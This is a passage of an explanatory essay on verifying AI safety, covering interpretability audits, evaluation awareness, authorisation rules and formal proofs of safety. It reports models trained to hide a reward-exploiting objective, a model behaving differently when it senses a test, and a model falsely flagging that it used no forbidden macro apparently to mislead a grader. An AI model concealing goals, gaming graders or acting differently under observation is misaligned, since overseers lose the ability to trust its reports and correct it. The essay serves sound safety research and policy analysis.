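Their autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the model's activations, so the descriptions miss 20 to 40% of it. They may explain a different share of the model's behaviour, because variance measures how large a part of the activation is, and a small part may matter a great deal. If an intention to deceive made up 0.1% of the variance, a reconstruction could score 99.9% and leave it out completely.

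Other measurements are closer to the model's behaviour. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations in 2024 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

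These gaps do little harm when a researcher wants to show that something is in a model, since finding and testing one feature is enough. They are much more serious for safety claims, which require showing that something is absent. An inspector who finds no sign of deception in the 80% that the tool reconstructs still has to argue that there is none in the other 20%.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether partial readings can still uncover a hidden flaw. A red team trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models. It first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

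Four blue teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer might, and did not find it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to elicit the objective from the model. The game is therefore good evidence that access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that interpretability does.

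Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that in later experiments, AI agents playing the same game succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may have been working as a search engine for incriminating text. In their own version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help under any conditions. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause even without any training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done.

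This is the best result so far for reading a model's internals, but it depended on choosing the right layer. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer included particular biases but never the general idea behind them. Bazzani and Mossing's version reads 28 layers at once, which should reduce this problem. An auditor of a new model also has no red team to confirm that there is anything to find.

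### Audits before release

Developers already use these methods on models they are about to release, mostly to learn whether a model recognises a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers then compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and found a direction that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

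The 8% figure shows that the measured rate of zero could not be trusted, and getting it required little understanding of the network. It is not the model's failure rate in real use, because subtracting a direction may have side effects besides removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

To read what Claude Opus 4.6 represented, Anthropic used descriptions in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the descriptions showed awareness of being tested. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions inside the company was 4%, and both of the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

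The researchers couldn't check these rates directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes, so they changed things that should affect the belief. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they added a direction representing being tested and fell when they subtracted it. The measure therefore changes as expected, but its level means little. On one test, in which the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, measured awareness was even lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch the relevant passage.

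The descriptions have also helped explain odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as "really" a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

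In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions, and then an attribution graph, indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied mainly on its own answer. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave the false report, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it.

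In these two cases, the reading suggested a hypothesis and other evidence confirmed it. A hypothesis about motive is harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a flag stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. The flag was false regardless of motive, but the descriptions are the only evidence that the model meant to deceive a grader.

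### When a better score is a worse reading

Every measure researchers have found for whether their tools are improving is a proxy, including the auditing game. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that do well in such games also help to explain behaviour that nobody planted.

The researchers began with real mistakes. For example, the model Gemma 3 had to explain code with a function that took two numbers, named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. A good explanation of the mistake should let someone predict the effect of that edit. The researchers collected many such edits, some that changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points and some that changed it by no more than 15. They then asked Claude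 Opus 4.8 to tell the two kinds apart, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that reads activations.

Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a third tool that answers questions about activations all failed to improve the predictor's predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a link between them. The English descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

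The tools have still succeeded in audits, where an auditor often doesn't know what to look for and a description can suggest something, such as a user who is "really" Russian. In this experiment, the question already contained the suggestion. But a regulator who wants to know what a model will do in untested situations needs the kind of prediction that the tools failed to improve.

Reconstruction is also a proxy. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for 500 rounds, tested them during training, and saw reconstruction diverge from its target.

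| Test of the descriptions | First 100 rounds | Rounds 100 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activation | Improved | Improved |
| Finding a secret word the model was hiding | Improved | Mostly improved |
| Telling whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Improved | Flat |
| Identifying a book's historical period | Improved | Declined |
| Naming a method the model used for a sum | Improved | Declined |

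The declines resemble the curves for reward models, where the true score peaked while the proxy kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited room, and that training gradually replaces what an auditor wants to know with whatever most helps the reconstructor. At the extreme, the verbaliser could just repeat the text. They also tried rewarding true statements, which caused a similar problem when done throughout training. The descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague statement is seldom false. Rewarding true statements only briefly, at the end of training, worked much better.

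A law that required developers to explain, say, 90% of the variance in a model's activations would therefore reward the wrong thing. A developer could comply by training its autoencoder for longer, and an inspector might learn less from the resulting tool.

### The ambitious and the pragmatic programmes

Amodei's 2025 essay is the best-known statement of hope for interpretability. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and wrote that Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own bet was five to ten years, and he worried that AI might become extremely powerful before then. He did not want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

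The 2027 deadline is now very close. Anthropic's tools have found real problems in real models, but no one has measured what share of problems they miss, and in October METR had doubts about the company's methods as a whole. Unless something changes quickly, the tools probably won't detect "most" problems by 2027, or detect them "reliably".

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Scores kept improving, but the team couldn't tell from them what the tools were good for. Results on practical tasks were disappointing. The team had expected a classifier built on features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. The team still finds sparse autoencoders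 useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It now prefers to try the simplest method first and to measure progress by "proxy tasks", such as finding a model's hidden goal.

The team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks too. A lie detector that responds only to a model's explicit thought that it should lie would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies carefully. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the metric will crowd out understanding altogether. That seems too pessimistic, since Karvonen and colleagues exposed the weakness of the auditing game by inventing a harder task. But their work suggests that a field that relies on such tasks has to keep replacing them, much as developers have to keep replacing benchmarks.

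Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also led the 2022 study of reward models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, whereas someone who understands the mechanism can see which changes would break it. He also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in small models that it trained to be easy to understand.

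Gao acknowledges that existing methods are far from fully explaining a model's features. With complete explanations, a researcher could calculate when each feature should be active, put those values into the model and lose no performance. On the strictest such tests that he knows of, every existing method scores exactly zero.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that a person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world. Answering just one question with certainty would still require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer.

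*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and making the assistant pass its findings through a short list of concepts that people can read. Karvonen and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this kind of training. Models that practised predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour got better at it in new settings. But this training works because anyone can check whether a prediction about behaviour came true. For a question like the one about the diamond, the assistant would need labels that people can't supply.

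Before the DeepMind team announced its change of course, its leader, Neel Nanda, had set out the sceptical case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't expect any current research, on models' internals or on their behaviour, to yield highly reliable methods for judging superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare them with, and failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that tests for one thing in a model's activations, and it needs so little compute that it can run all the time.

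Gao and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Gao argues about what might be possible after years of work, while Nanda argues about what a developer can rely on now. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports Nanda on the second question.

### Authorising AI without explaining it

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that AI can be authorised without anyone being able to explain a model's internals. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. They want to authorise AI in the same way, one use at a time, because a model's ability varies so much between similar tasks. In one experiment, consultants with AI did better than those without it on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to get one managerial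 problem right.

They propose six requirements for each use. It must stay within a defined domain, someone must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the results after release. There must also be a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if not, and

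coverage = the lowest of the six scores.

A system that meets five of the six therefore scores 0, whereas an average would give it 0.83. This rule is demanding, but it sensibly guards against trading one safeguard for another. Konrad and colleagues grade how well five existing fields, including medicine and credit, meet the requirements, and each field has at least one low grade. Medicine's low grade is for monitoring. Only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

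The method suits errors that are frequent and easy to check. Suppose a hospital adopts a model that misses 2% of tumours, and the rate later rises to 4%. If the hospital confirms 500 tumours a month by other means, it should see about 20 misses a month instead of 10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, so the hospital can notice within a month or two and stop using the model without knowing what went wrong inside the network.

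Rare failures don't leave that kind of record, and a model waiting for a chance to misbehave has a perfect record until it is too late to revoke its permission. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here, because surgeons rarely fail together, while a million copies of one model share the same flaw. A check can only catch what the checker can see, which was the problem in the diamond example.

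Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting internals is probably the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but they argue that detection is not the same as control. They cite a clinical study in which a model's internal representations identified hazards better than its answers did, by 53 percentage points. This is a fair objection to treating an explained model as safe. But the gap is also a good reason to read the internals, because an alarm connected to those representations could have caught many hazards that the answers missed.

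Their own rule is stricter about the hardest cases than it first appears. When nobody can check a model's outputs, they would let the model advise an accountable person but not act on its own. An AI company that lets agents run safety experiments unsupervised might well fail to meet that rule, because it is so hard to detect when agents deliberately underperform.

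## Formal proofs of safety from a model of the world

A hospital can stop using an AI model when its error rate rises, but this doesn't protect against a disaster that only has to happen once. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of highly capable systems show beforehand that the chance of serious harm is below an agreed limit. The group of 17 includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone can't show this, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. OpenAI, for example, spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

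The proposal depends on a detailed model of the AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them, but the system itself can stay opaque. The surroundings may be easier to model than the system. For example, the rules of chess are short, but nobody could write down everything a strong chess program has learned. The model still has to predict consequences, so it must contain far more than the mapping from states to responses in the good regulator theorem.

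### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* takes a state of the world and an action and gives the possible results, with probabilities where they are known. A *safety specification* defines which results are acceptable and assigns each combination of AI system and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of a violation. A *verifier* calculates that number or proves a limit on it.

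Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir that overflows above a level of 100, and the level is now 90. Nobody can forecast the rain exactly, so the world model states only that between 0 and 5 units flow in each hour. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The AI system proposes to release 2 units an hour for three hours. In the worst case, the level reaches

90 + 3 × (5 − 2) = 99,

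so the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject the same plan for four hours, because the level could reach 102. The verifier doesn't need to know why the AI system chose the plan, or how large its network is.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the way this model treats rain, by listing everything they might do rather than predicting what they will do. The proof then has to cover every possibility. This is safe but can be very restrictive, since few useful plans are harmless no matter what people do.

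The model may also be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 1,000 per hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. The reservoir might still be fine after a year, but the proof would provide almost no evidence of it. A 99% guarantee for a year would require a model that goes wrong no more than about once in 870,000 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. During that time, a monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller would take over if they diverged.

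They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can read | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
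| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Formal rules written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
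| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same sampling, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

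Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. The AI agents that OpenAI uses to search for misbehaviour are at about Level 4. A high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another, because a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator shows only what will happen in the simulator.

### The aircraft networks

Engineers have proved properties of small neural networks for years. In the classic example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

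Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score.

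One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Formally, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, its heading is almost exactly opposite, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Infinitely many combinations of inputs meet these conditions, so tests could never cover them all.

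Reluplex proves the property by searching for a counterexample. Each of the network's 300 internal nodes computes a weighted sum x of earlier values and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of x. Once every node's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ on–off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these are impossible. For instance, the nodes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can't both be on. Reluplex leaves most nodes undecided and tries a node's possible states only when it can't make progress otherwise, which lets it rule out many combinations together. If no combination allows a counterexample, the property holds.

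Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours of computing time. They left out three networks that handle aircraft already clear of conflict and at least a minute from reaching the same height, presumably because carrying on may be the right advice there.

They assumed that the sensors were accurate, and their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have invalidated a result. They also did not prove that following the advice prevents collisions. At the speeds in the head-on property, the aircraft would close the gap in less than a second, and the strongest turn changes course by only three degrees a second. The property requires the advice to be sensible in an obvious case. It relates inputs to outputs, while Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about outcomes, which also need a world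 model.

Two other properties did not hold. In one case, the program found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. In the other, 35 of 36 networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

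### How far verification has scaled

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares verification tools on speed and scale. The 2025 problems still included the aircraft networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network that year was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the questions about that network were narrow, such as whether changing a few pixels of one picture could change its label.

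Transformers are harder to verify. The 2025 competition included two that classify images, which their proposers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. Each had about 70,000 parameters, so a language model with a trillion parameters is more than ten million times larger.

Language models also accept too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try every text, so a practical proof has to cover a set of texts described by a formal pattern. Such proofs are still narrow. At the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one behaviour, closing quotation marks correctly. The proof covers a component built for the purpose rather than the original network's own mechanism,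 and the paper includes a counterexample from outside the chosen set of prompts.

Checking a model's proposed actions, as in the reservoir example, avoids this problem, but then everything depends on the world model and the specification.

### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world isn't one. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It ruled out certain failures caused by bugs but did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

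Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about a million times as much storage.

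A commenter on the post objected that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That needs only a list of pathogens and a reliable way to compare sequences with it, which is practical, though the list won't include a pathogen nobody has thought of. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a machine that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a substance harmful to health, with the relationship between molecular structure and disease as its world model. Dickson is right about that example. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

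Dalrymple and colleagues give two main replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage if people read the assumptions and don't rely only on the word "guaranteed". The second is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated, catastrophic plan must be predicting the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This doesn't show that the model would be good enough for a verifier, which has to account for every route an attacker could take, not just one that works.

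A proof can be correct but describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether the machine's circuits match it, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't check at all. Regulators would therefore also need regular physical inspections.

### Specifying harm

An appendix to the 2024 paper offers a definition of harm. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a medical system recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.4, when another treatment would have left them at 0.7. The recommendation was harmful if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. A verifier can apply either default, but someone has to choose it.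 Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

Specifying what a program should do is also much easier than specifying everything it shouldn't cause. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter imagines a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a remote database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact. The commenter thinks proving a piece of DNA harmless would be harder still, because biologists don't have the body's source code.

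Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measurable stand-in for harm may fail under strong optimisation, as Goodhart's law predicts. Their proposal reduces the pressure to over-optimise because a system can fully meet a specification and then gains nothing by going further, unlike with a score that can always rise. But a capable system that searches through many plans may still find one that meets the specification in an unintended way. If the specification for the diamond vault required only that the camera show a diamond, a plan to fake the video could be proved to meet it.

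### Rice's theorem

Verification also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out any general procedure that can always determine correctly whether a program has a given behavioural property, such as never sending a launch command. The theorem applies to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed for the launch command. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then sends the command. The new program would send the command if and only if P finishes, so the procedure would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

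The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so it is a weaker objection than it sounds. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems so that verification is possible. A power station's operators could run only programs that have been proved safe, though this would also exclude some safe programs that lack a proof.

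Rice's theorem also does not apply to the aircraft networks, which always finish after a fixed number of operations. A computer could in principle settle any of the questions that Katz and colleagues asked, but the computing time may be impractical. They showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Rice's theorem matters more for an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs.

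Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example of designing for verification. An automated tool extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as a short program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark wants to outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as the law already does for drugs. The comparison supports bounds more than it supports proofs, because drug regulators get their figures from trials.

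### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into developing these ideas, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, designed the programme to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids. He wanted this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

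The programme has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the search for a team to train specialised AI for the work because leading companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, took over as director.

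Ammann's revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. Ammann now considers timely international agreement about gatekeepers unlikely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

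Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because most of what has to be modelled is software, whose rules are already written down. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. ARIA says it changed focus for the sake of speed, and it still hopes to reach energy grids and clinical trials later, so the change doesn't show that modelling physical systems has failed.

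But the programme now differs from what the 2024 paper proposed. A verified firewall limits the damage a hostile AI system can do through a network, but not what the system does elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

### When proofs become cheap

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. They were right, and if anything too cautious. That year, AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in formal languages that a computer can check.

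This removes much of one obstacle that Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, when they wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. AI can now do more of that labour, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people have read closely. ARIA's eight projects are meant to find out whether the success in mathematics carries over to large, messy programs.

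Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A person has to notice this mistake before they can fix it by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

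Dalrymple argued in 2025 that proofs are harder to game than tests because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the proof itself, but a model trained to get proofs past a checker can still exploit a careless specification. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and her programme funds tools that help people examine these. AI can also help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree, but people still have to decide which one they meant.

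Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and the evidence so far fits. A specification is a proxy for what people want, and how close it comes depends on the task. "No message passes without a valid key" is very nearly what a firewall operator wants, and an expert can check the wording in a few minutes. A specification for an AI system that gives medical advice needs something like the default value in the definition of harm, and a proof would still hold if someone set that value too low.
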